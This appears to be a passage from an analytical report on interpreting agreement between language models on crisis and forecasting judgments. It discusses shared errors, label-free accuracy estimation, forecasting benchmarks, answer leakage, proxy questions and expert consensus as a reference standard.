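### Six reasons why two models might agree

Two models might read the same intelligence file and both conclude that a neighbouring country is preparing to strike, or both recommend the same response. The table lists six possible explanations for their agreement and what we would expect to see under each.

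| Explanation | If the truth comes out | If one reverses the key evidence in the file | If one rewords the question or shuffles the options | If one tells the models which aims to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right, for separate reasons | Answer is true | Only the model that relied on it changes | No change | No change |
| Both read the same evidence correctly, and it points to the truth | Answer is true | Both change | No change | No change |
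| The evidence misled everyone | Answer is false | Both change | No change | No change |
| Shared training habits | Either | Neither changes | No change | No change |
| Wording or answer options | Either | Neither changes | Answers change | No change |
| Shared values (for recommendations) | May not settle it | Either | No change | Answers change |

Any two rows differ in at least one column, so some observation would distinguish each pair of explanations. Most of these observations can be made without knowing the truth. The exception is telling whether both models read the evidence correctly or were both misled by it, because they reason the same way in both cases and only the facts differ.

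Real cases will be less clear than the table, because several explanations can apply at once and reversing the evidence may trigger a different habit. Finding out why models agree also doesn't establish whether their answer is right. For example, two models that always predict caution from a cautious-looking adversary will often be correct.

Evidence from questions with known answers supports some of these explanations. In the nine-judge study of sentence pairs, Kohli found that "contradiction" made up 51% of the wrong answers on items that every model missed, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of all items. The models seem to share either a habit of choosing that label or an interpretation of it.

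Two models can also choose the same letter on a multiple-choice question because they are biased toward the same option positions, even if they would not agree on the content of the answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini 48 graduate-level science questions, then shuffled the four options twice. The content of the most common answer stayed the same across the different orders on only 56% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained.

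Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, argue that agreement alone cannot establish whether two models are independent. Both of their own tests require questions whose answers can be checked. They first test whether two models fail together more often than each question's difficulty would predict, measuring difficulty by how often other models fail. They then test whether the two models choose the same wrong option more often than its general appeal would predict.

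### Agreement on random strings

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested models on questions with no correct answer. They showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Several pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for how often each model picks each letter, reached 0.35. If models used all four letters equally often, that would mean matching on about 51% of strings, compared with 25% by chance.

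The models must have responded in similar ways to the strings themselves, because kappa already corrects for a shared preference for one letter. The researchers attribute this to shared inductive biases, which are tendencies that come from the models' design and training. A simpler cue might explain part of the agreement. For example, some strings contain one of the four letters, and two models that both copied it would match.

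So two models can agree even when neither has any evidence about the answer. But 0.35 was the highest value for any pair, and subtracting it from agreement on crisis judgments would not isolate the "real" agreement. Crisis questions contain evidence, which may override whatever drives the models' choices when there is none.

### Eight models on nuclear decisions

Agreement between models on crisis judgments is hard to interpret when there is no answer key, as in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark compared eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, each with a fixed set of responses. Varying the country that receives the advice and adding framing sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every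 prompt five times, with the options in random order.

For every pair of models, the researchers shuffled the models' answers between the two within each scenario 10,000 times. They counted the pair as different if the observed gap between the two models' answers was larger than shuffling would plausibly produce.

| Decision | Scenarios | Options | Pairs that differed, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
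| How far to escalate a crisis | 76 | 5 | 27 |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | 25 | 2 | 10 |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme | 25 | 3 | 5 |
| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 25 | 2 | 0 |

On the last decision, every model advised against seeking nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time. Nothing in the data shows that this advice was wrong. The agreement could be a shared error if some of these states would have been safer with nuclear weapons, but the models may also all be right, or they may share a value, since opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons is common in writing on the subject. The models also had only two options, "pursue non-proliferation" and "pursue proliferation", which may have made one answer look like the responsible one.

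The result also does not prove that the models are the same. A test can miss a real difference, and 25 scenarios give it less power than 76. The bigger problem is that the answers varied so little that a difference could hardly appear. If two models each choose the same option 99% of the time, they will match on about 98% of questions even if their rare exceptions are unrelated. The models might still disagree about when a threatened state should want nuclear weapons, and scenarios with a stronger case for them could reveal that.

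Fixed options can also hide differences between models. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 28 of 72 responses on the other decisions. On arms control they chose it in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Two models that picked "cooperate" from the original list might have attached different conditions.

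The models differ on escalation, but they could still share errors. The proportion of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. With five options, two models can give different answers that are both wrong, and all eight could be too ready to threaten nuclear force. The benchmark also compares how often models choose each option, which differs from the agreement rate because two models could each recommend a threat in 20% of cases but in different crises.

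Similarity in one area did not carry over to another. DeepSeek and GLM were the closest pair on escalation but far apart on arms control. Llama and Qwen were close on opposing another state's nuclear programme but clearly different on escalation.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from largely the same team, had similar results. It tested seven older models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers state that the evaluation has no ground truth, and they present the results as preferences rather than mistakes. In the newer study, answers also varied between repeated runs and with the country receiving the advice.

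### When agreement is evidence of being right

It would be wrong to conclude that agreement means nothing. For yes/no questions, the chance that an answer is right, given that both models chose it, is the share that both get right divided by the share on which they agree:

(1 − p₁ − p₂ + q) / (1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2q)

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong, q, is 4%, and an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If q is 15%, an agreed answer is right 83% of the time. If they make all the same mistakes, it is right 80% of the time, the same as for either model alone.

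For two models with equal error rates below 50%, an answer they agree on is therefore more likely to be right, on average, than one model's answer alone, unless they share every error, in which case it is equally likely. If both models are wrong more than half the time, agreement makes an answer less likely to be right. Someone who treats agreement as confirmation assumes that the models are usually right and that their errors are mostly separate. In the two cases of 90% agreement from the start of this section, answers that the models agree on are right 100% of the time if p is 5%, but only 72% if p is 30%.

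Some engineers use the rate at which a second model agrees with the first to estimate the first model's accuracy. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives the condition for this to work. In the notation used here, the agreement rate equals the first model's accuracy when q = p₂/2, meaning that the first model shares exactly half of the second model's errors. The estimate is too low if it shares fewer and too high if it shares more.

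Ding tested how well agreement predicts correctness when one model answers the same question many times. Fifty-three people, mostly working from their own prompts, collected 50 answers per question on graduate-level science and competition mathematics, 265,000 in total. A model's majority answer was more likely to be right when more of its answers agreed, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. In 77% of cases on the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

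That last figure is for a 2025 model answering without step-by-step reasoning, and newer models should do better. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%, on a smaller sample. Stopping sampling once the answers converged also reduced the number of samples needed for the same error rate by 60%.

Ding then compared models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the same 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected from their overall preferences among wrong options. The numbers are small, and a few of the answer keys may be wrong. All four models in the comparison missed the same six questions. On one of these, they all chose D when the key was B, which could be a shared error or a mistake in the key.

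Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried to infer the truth from agreement by pooling 125 answers from five open models to each yes/no question. They compared five ways of combining the answers, including majority voting and weighting by stated confidence. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as a coin toss. The models were better at predicting what other models would answer than at finding the truth.

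The researchers suggest treating predicted agreement as a warning sign of shared failure and using it to flag questions for further checking. This is sensible when a shared error would have serious consequences. But if the models are right more often than not, their agreement is still not evidence against the answer.

### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

Several statistical methods estimate each model's error rate without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for patient records in which nobody knows the true response. It estimates the true answers from the observers' reports, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, then re-estimates each observer's reliability against those answers. It repeats both steps until the results settle. These methods usually depend on the assumption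 that, given the true answer, one observer's mistake reveals nothing about another's.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) started from the agreement identity. If errors are independent, q = p₁p₂, and the identity becomes

2a − 1 = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)

Three models provide three equations of this kind and three unknown error rates. Writing a₁₂ for the agreement rate between models 1 and 2, and so on, one can solve for the first model:

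(1 − 2p₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the three agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so p₁ is either 10% or 90%. There are two solutions because of the relabelling problem. If the models beat chance, the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%.

Now suppose that all three models are wrong 20% of the time, but models 1 and 2 are wrong together on 15% of questions while model 3 errs independently. Models 1 and 2 agree 90% of the time, and each agrees with model 3 68% of the time. The same formula gives error rates of about 5%, 5% and 30%, so the two models that share mistakes appear far more accurate than the independent one. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) derives this bias for a closely related method. A government that used these estimates to choose models would drop model 3, the only one whose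 answers could have revealed the mistakes that models 1 and 2 share.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, objects to the independence assumption. Models may err more often when the true answer is yes than when it is no. Their errors will then be correlated over the whole set of questions, even if they are independent within each group, and q will not equal p₁p₂.

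Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this problem by estimating each model's accuracy on the two groups separately. If errors are independent within each group, the covariance between any two models' answers is the product of two numbers, one for each model, that depend on the models' accuracies. Three or more models are enough to find these numbers except for their sign, which the researchers settle by assuming that most models beat chance. They then use the answers of three models at a time to estimate how often the true answer is yes. The method attributes all the covariance between models to the truth, so it counts shared mistakes as accuracy.

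The difficulty isn't specific to any one method. Suppose three models each interpret the evidence correctly 90% of the time, and their misreadings are independent. In one scenario, the evidence always points to the right answer, and in another, it points to the wrong answer on a quarter of the questions.

| | Evidence never misleads | Evidence misleads on 25% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 73% | 73% |
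| A given model is the only dissenter | 9% | 9% |
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 30% |
| Joint error rate of each pair | 1% | 21% |
| Phi | 0 | 0.57 |

The models' answers follow the same pattern in both worlds, so any method that uses only the answers must give the same result for both. An independence-based method will report a 10% error rate and no shared error in each. Adding more models that rely on the same evidence does not change this. These methods estimate how closely each model follows whatever the models have in common, which may not be the truth.

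Some methods allow limited dependence. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell also estimate dependence between errors, by looking for the solution closest to independence. Here that solution is the left-hand column, even if the right-hand one is true. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) adds a single number for the correlation among repeated answers from one model. A version that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings tested. But the new method also assumes a particular form of correlation, and it cannot identify the error rates when every repetition gives the same answer (a correlation of one).

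Defenders reply that independence only has to hold roughly. Jaffe and colleagues report competitive results on real data where it did not hold exactly. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* reports that adding logical constraints, such as that nothing is both a bird and a fish, gave better results than earlier methods. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem of multiple solutions with a similar one in error-correcting codes. A code can't rule out that many bits flipped at once, but engineers still rely on it because they know that good hardware rarely fails that way.

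These methods can also reveal some of their own failures. In one test with correlated classifiers, Corrada-Emmanuel's formula for the share of yes answers produced an imaginary number, a clear sign that the independence assumption was false. A later paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), uses disagreement to trigger alarms when at least one model must fall below a chosen standard. This approach is limited, as the paper notes, because complete agreement rules out no possible set of scores.

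The defence is reasonable when engineers have grounds to expect small, scattered errors and want to know which classifier is best. It is weaker for language models, because Kim and colleagues found that their errors overlap heavily on questions with known answers. A method that works despite a little dependence also can't necessarily measure dependence, which is the aim here. In the table of two worlds, even the self-checks would flag no problem. Checking for contradictions between answers can do somewhat better, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) derives a lower bound on shared error that needs no labels.

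The agreement identity becomes useful once the error rates come from somewhere else. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that, given two models' individual performance, only one error correlation is consistent with their answers. For the joint error rate, one rearranges the identity:

q = (a − 1 + p₁ + p₂) / 2

If two models agree on 90% of crisis judgments and each has an error rate of 10%, both are wrong on 5% of them. If each error rate is really 20%, both are wrong on 15%. Using an error rate measured on easier questions could therefore make shared error look much rarer than it is.

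## Substitute questions that resolve

Questions that resolve can supply the error rates that crisis judgments lack. For example, researchers can ask whether a leader's forces will cross the border before 1 June instead of whether the leader intends to invade. The question about the crossing is a proxy question, which stands in for a related one that does not resolve.

### A bluff, a deterred attack and a late decision

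One way to use a proxy is to ask models about intent and score their answers by whether the crossing later happened. This works only when intent and outcome match.

| Case | Had the leader decided to attack when the models answered? | Did the forces cross by the date? | Is the key right about intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff: troops mass at the border to win concessions | No | No | Yes |
| Successful deterrent threat: a warning makes the leader call off an attack | Yes | No | No |
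| Attack decided late | No | Yes | No |

A bluff and a deterred attack can leave the same public record, in which troops gather and then go home, so outcomes alone can't show which entries in the key are wrong. Suppose that in 100 crises, 10 leaders call off attacks they had decided on, and 5 others decide to attack only after the models have answered. The key would then mark two models that read every leader correctly as wrong on the same 15 crises, giving them a joint error rate of 15% and a phi of 1.

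The alternative is to ask the models about the crossing itself. The answer key is then correct, but a model can be right for the wrong reason. In the deterred case, one model may expect no crossing because it thinks the leader is bluffing, and another because it expects the warning to work. Both score well, although the first has misread the leader. Extra proxies, such as whether the leader brings up ammunition and field hospitals, can help separate the two models. A leader who means to attack is more likely to do this, though a thorough bluffer will too.

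### The transfer assumption

Drawing conclusions about intent from questions about crossings requires assuming that models' errors on the proxy questions resemble their errors on the real ones. The strong form of this transfer assumption is that the joint error rate or phi carries over. A weaker form requires only that each model's error rate carries over. The weaker form is enough for yes/no questions, because the agreement identity then gives the joint error rate from those individual rates and how often two models agree on the crisis judgments themselves.

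Disagreement between models can show that the weaker form of the assumption is false. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of proxy questions but disagree on 30% of questions about intent. Their error rates on intent must then add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them does worse on intent than on the proxies. A lower rate of disagreement would not confirm the assumption, since the models could still share many errors.

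The assumption would gain support if phi stayed about the same across many kinds of resolvable question, including those closest to intent, such as whether a leader will carry out a stated threat. Existing evidence gives some reason for doubt. *ForecastBench* (2024) is a benchmark that scores people's and models' forecasts of future events as those events resolve. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In 2024 the best model scored 0.122, about the same as the general public's 0.121. When the researchers added questions about combinations of events, the public scored 0.096 and the best model 0.130.

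*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a similar gap for conditional questions, such as how likely a crash is if a certain party wins. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had found that models were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, though its researchers expected gradual improvement. Recommendations in a crisis depend on such conditional judgments. The nuclear decision benchmark also found that pairs of models that were close on one kind of decision were far apart on another, so a correlation measured on border crossings may not hold for judgments of intent.

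### Spiro's 568 questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how far three models' forecasting errors overlap. It used 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, that resolved between 2019 and 2025 and had at least 20 human forecasters each. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro only each question's title and background text, and each model answered with a single probability. Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't.

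| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Average error (directional bias) | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | Not reported |

The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. The correlations for the other two pairs of models were 0.75 and 0.74, and the mean across all three pairs was 0.77. All three models overestimated the probability of events on average.

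Spiro breaks down bias by subject, but not correlation. On 109 geopolitics questions, the three models had an average bias of +0.074, the lowest of five categories (technology had the highest, at +0.249). With so few questions, a rough 95% range for the geopolitics figure is about zero to +0.14. Before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the human crowd had almost the same bias on geopolitics, +0.068. Spiro suggests that the models learned such biases from what people write. Consistent with this, human and model biases in that period had a correlation of 0.87 across categories, though there were only five categories to compare.

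Spiro also looked for influence in the other direction, from the models to the crowd, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but a general movement towards the eventual answer accounted for this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

### Outcome noise

Spiro concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise". The error correlation of 0.77 can't establish that, because every forecaster's error is a forecast minus the same outcome. If two people answer 50% to every question, their errors are both −0.5 when an event happens and both +0.5 when it doesn't, so the correlation is 1, even if 50% was the best possible forecast each time.

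Now suppose each event really has a 50% chance, and two forecasters report that chance with independent random slips that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which both errors share. Each forecaster's slips add a variance of 0.01 that they do not share. The correlation is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 0.96

although the forecasters' mistakes are completely unrelated. Outcome noise, meaning variation in events that even the best forecast could not predict, produces all of this correlation. As forecasters improve, their own slips shrink and the correlation rises towards 1, so the measure makes better forecasters look more alike in their mistakes.

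(The same problem affects phi if one counts any forecast on the wrong side of 50% as an error. If every event has a 20% chance, two ideal forecasters will both be "wrong" on the same fifth of the questions.)

The published averages allow a rough correction for outcome noise. Each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the best forecast available at the time, plus the gap between that best forecast and the outcome. If the best forecast takes account of everything the models knew, these two parts are uncorrelated, and the second part, the outcome noise, adds the same amount to every variance and covariance. Spiro's figures give an average error variance of about 0.163 and an average covariance of about 0.125. The crowd's Brier score of 0.084 is a ceiling on outcome noise for anyone with the crowd's information, because no forecaster can be expected to score better than the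 noise allows. Subtracting 0.084 from both figures gives a correlation of 0.041 / 0.079, or about 0.5, while subtracting nothing gives about 0.77. On these assumptions, the correlation between the models' departures from the best forecast was between 0.5 and 0.77.

So outcome noise probably doesn't explain the whole result. But the crowd could follow the news while a question was open, and the models couldn't search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of forecasting studies, reports that removing search from one system made its Brier score 3.6 times worse. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore come from information all three models lacked rather than evidence they all misread.

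Spiro also compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from Mannes, Soll and Larrick's 2014 study of crowd judgment. That study used different questions, and error correlations depend heavily on how unpredictable the questions are. If outcome noise on Spiro's questions was near 0.084, the errors of two people with unbiased forecasts, unrelated mistakes and Brier scores of 0.16 would already have a correlation of about 0.5. The comparison therefore can't show that models share errors three to five times as strongly as people do.

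### Better measures

For a fairer human baseline, people would forecast the same questions as the models, on the same day and from the same evidence. Outcome noise would then add the same amount to the covariance of every pair, human or model. If model pairs still had a higher covariance than human pairs, the models would share some error that does not come from the unpredictability of events. In a simulation, one can also repeat the same crisis many times and score forecasts against how often each outcome occurs. Some methods score forecasters against one another without using any outcome.

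Directional bias is another useful measure, because outcome noise averages out over many questions. The overall biases in Spiro's study are at least four times their standard errors, so the three models shared a tendency to expect too many events. If the same bias applied to attacks, two governments using these models would both tend to overestimate the chance of an attack.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a more complete method, illustrated with a forecaster who predicts whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25%. One who learns the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this variation reflects information. One who hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first will also say 0% or 50%, but that variation is noise. A forecaster who thinks the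 coin favours heads will forecast too high on average, which is bias.

The example also shows that an error correlation doesn't distinguish shared good information from a shared mistake. If two forecasters both learn the first toss, they make identical forecasts, and their errors have a correlation of 1. The same is true if both rely on the same unrelated toss. But the first pair has a Brier score of 0.125 and the second 0.25, compared with 0.1875 for always forecasting 25%.

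For real events, the method assumes that an event happens when a hidden quantity Z* is above zero, and that each forecaster bases a probability on an imperfect reading Z of that quantity. Z* has a variance of 1, and both quantities follow normal distributions. Then

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The method needs forecasts of many events to separate bias, information and noise. Satopää and colleagues applied it to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, recoding the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Thirty days before questions resolved, untrained individuals had a Brier score of 0.19, and teams of superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records, had a score of 0.08. About half of the difference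 came from less noise, and the rest came from less bias and more information. Most groups of ordinary forecasters overestimated the chance of change, much as Spiro's models overestimated the chance of a "yes".

Satopää and colleagues point out that forecasts of the same event can be correlated because of "shared information or shared misconceptions". Their model estimates the covariance of forecasters' readings but doesn't separate these two sources. It does suggest a lower bound on shared noise, because two forecasters can't share more valid information than the less informed one has. If their information levels are 0.3 and 0.4, their readings have a covariance of 0.5, and the noise is unrelated to the valid signals, then at least 0.2 of the covariance must come from shared noise.

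Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues applied the method to language models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They trained five copies of one open model on the same 7,076 resolved questions, changing only the scoring rule used to reward forecasts. Versions with similar overall accuracy had different mixtures of bias, information and noise. This is also a reason for caution about transfer, because training on questions that resolve may change a model's errors on those questions without changing how it judges intent.

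### Newer models and the value of a different one

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, studied which forecasts are worth combining. They gave five models 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, with research material for each question. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to forecast. Gemini, GPT-5 and Kimi made similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and the trained model differed more from Gemini.

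The researchers then tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models. The best team took two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Teams were scored on a scale where always answering 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. The best team without Grok scored about 1.7 points lower, even though Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers picked and scored the teams on the same questions and calculated no confidence intervals, so the order of the models is more reliable than the exact figures.

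The reason a different model helps is an identity about averages:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the average forecast

Suppose two models forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 away from their mean of 70%, so the average squared distance from the mean is 0.01. Subtracting that from 0.10 gives 0.09, the squared error of the mean forecast. The squared distance doesn't depend on the outcome, so even for a hidden fact that never comes out, we can calculate exactly how far the mean forecast's squared error falls below the models' average. The remaining error, including all the error the models share, is still unknown.

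The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top one, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and have had no chance to compete since. The institute acknowledges that its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

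Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Its ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead is now 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Either weak members or shared errors could explain why such a large team did not do better.

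These results show that error rates have fallen since Spiro's models, but they don't reveal how often the best systems are wrong together.

### Misreading leaders

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch, examines the reasoning behind bad forecasts. The researchers assembled 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had resolved by the end of the year, about 11% of them on international security and diplomacy. AI agents researched the questions in a fixed collection of about 15 million documents. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate single agent, with a Brier score of 0.131.

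Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 questions on which this agent had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with the company's more accurate system. They judged most of the forecasts good but unlucky. On 24 questions they found serious errors of strategic reasoning. In the errors about the outside world, the agent had mainly misjudged whether political or business leaders would do what they had said, or misunderstood what those leaders wanted.

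In one case, a Nigerian university union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said the next phase would be "total". The agent gave a 72% chance of a new national strike, and 75% on a second run. The company's better system gave 30%. No new national strike happened, and the union signed an agreement with the government in December. The agent had treated a bargaining threat as a commitment. It had read the president's remark that the union would meet again before deciding, but left it out of its final reasoning.

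In another case, the agent gave a Brazilian environmental bill a 30% chance of passing because the bill had stalled so often. The forecast didn't account for the UN climate summit Brazil was about to host, where the country would want to show progress. The bill passed twelve days before the summit opened.

Misjudging whether a threat is serious is an error that matters in a crisis, so these cases give some support for using proxies. However, a threat of a labor strike is very different from a military threat, and the review covered only one model, so other models may not share its errors. The reviewers also chose cases by how accurate the forecasts were, so outcome bias is hard to rule out. Comparing the agent with a better system helps, but that system's lead on a given question also depends partly on how the question resolved.

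Repeated failure is hard to interpret even within one model. When the same agent forecast 200 questions chosen for their difficulty eight times each, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50% for 89 of the questions. Liptay and colleagues point out that some of these events may simply have been surprising, so a forecast of 20% could still have been excellent.

### Leaked answers

Researchers often test models on past events because they don't want to wait for new ones to resolve. The danger is that answers leak. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways this happens:

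- **Training data.** A model may know about events after its official cutoff date. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November once the researchers told it that its cutoff was later. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit.)
- **Search.** Search engines apply date limits unreliably, and they rank old pages using what became important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute.
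- **The choice of questions.** If a test in 2024 includes the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not yet have resolved. At least 3.8% of questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw.

Leaked answers can make shared error look rarer while either raising or lowering phi. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and both wrong on 15%, so phi is 0.29. If both have seen the answers to a random 27% of the questions, the joint error rate drops to 11% and phi rises to 0.36. If only one has seen them, the joint error rate still drops to 11%, but phi falls to 0.23.

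Spiro flagged as possible leaks 154 questions, 27% of the total, on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Without them, the mean correlation was almost the same, at 0.78. But this filter also removes easy questions that the models answered without leaked information, and it misses leaks that reached only one or two models. The studies reviewed in *AI forecasting in 2026* found that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well either. The safest test uses events that haven't happened yet. A fixed collection of old documents is a good alternative if the model's training data ends before the outcomes were known. Liptay and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7 because its training data ran to January 2026 and it showed signs of knowing the answers.

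Models can also share a source that gives them a forecast rather than the answer. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and some entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had clearly beaten the price they received. Two models that stay close to the same price will share its errors. In a secret crisis there may be no market to copy, so their errors could be quite different.

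### Which questions resolve

Even without leaks, resolvable questions are an unusual sample. Each needs clear criteria that someone can check within a reasonable time, so test designers usually discard ambiguous cases. In a crisis, the ambiguous cases may be the ones in which an adversary is hiding something.

ForecastBench shows how much the sources of questions can shape a sample. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown that lists 3,353 questions on security and defence. Of these, 3,220 come from a database of armed conflicts and follow a few fixed templates, such as whether violence in a region will increase. A model can do well on these by extrapolating from past counts, without judging anyone's intentions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly of this automatically generated type and cover short periods.

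News reports are another common source, but they mostly cover things that happened and rarely mention that a border stayed quiet. Questions written from them can therefore include too many attacks, or describe events so specific that nobody would have asked about them beforehand.

Rare events also make shared error hard to measure. If 5% of crises lead to an attack, a model that always predicts 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Yet the model gives no useful warning of any attack. Two such models would miss every attack together, and this would barely affect an average score over many kinds of question. Measuring shared misses requires enough questions on which an attack happened, scored separately from the rest.

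### Opening the archives

Some hidden facts about intent eventually come out. Decades after a crisis, a government may release minutes, orders and diplomatic cables that show what its leaders had decided and when. These records can show whether a leader was bluffing or had planned an attack that a threat deterred, which can't be determined from whether a border was crossed. They can also show that a leader had not yet decided.

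Archives also allow a direct test of the transfer assumption. Researchers could give models the evidence the other side had on a particular day, then ask whether the leader had decided to attack and whether forces would cross the border by a set date. They could check the first answer against the archive and the second against what happened. If two models' joint error rates were similar on both questions over many crises, proxies would be a more credible guide to intent.

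The archives can also be incomplete or misleading. Governments choose what to release, some decisions are never written down, and leaders may mislead their own officials. Famous cases will be in the models' training data, so the best material would be newly released papers on little-known crises, used before historians write about them. There may be few such papers, and they will concern leaders, weapons and governments from several decades ago.

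## Expert consensus as a reference standard

When no outcome will ever settle a question, researchers can use expert consensus, the majority or average judgment of a panel of specialists, in place of ground truth. This measures how far a model departs from the panel, which is the same as error only if the panel is right.

For yes/no questions, one can work out how a fallible panel distorts the joint error rate. If the panel and both models are wrong, nobody counts a mistake. If only the panel is wrong, both models look wrong. So

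measured q = true q − share where the panel and both models are wrong + share where only the panel is wrong

Both corrections come from questions the panel gets wrong, so the true joint error rate q can differ from the measured rate by at most the panel's own error rate. If the panel errs on at most 10% of questions, the measured rate is within 10 percentage points of q. That bound is useful if the measured rate is 40%, but much less so if it is 6%.

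### Polls of scholars before two Russian attacks

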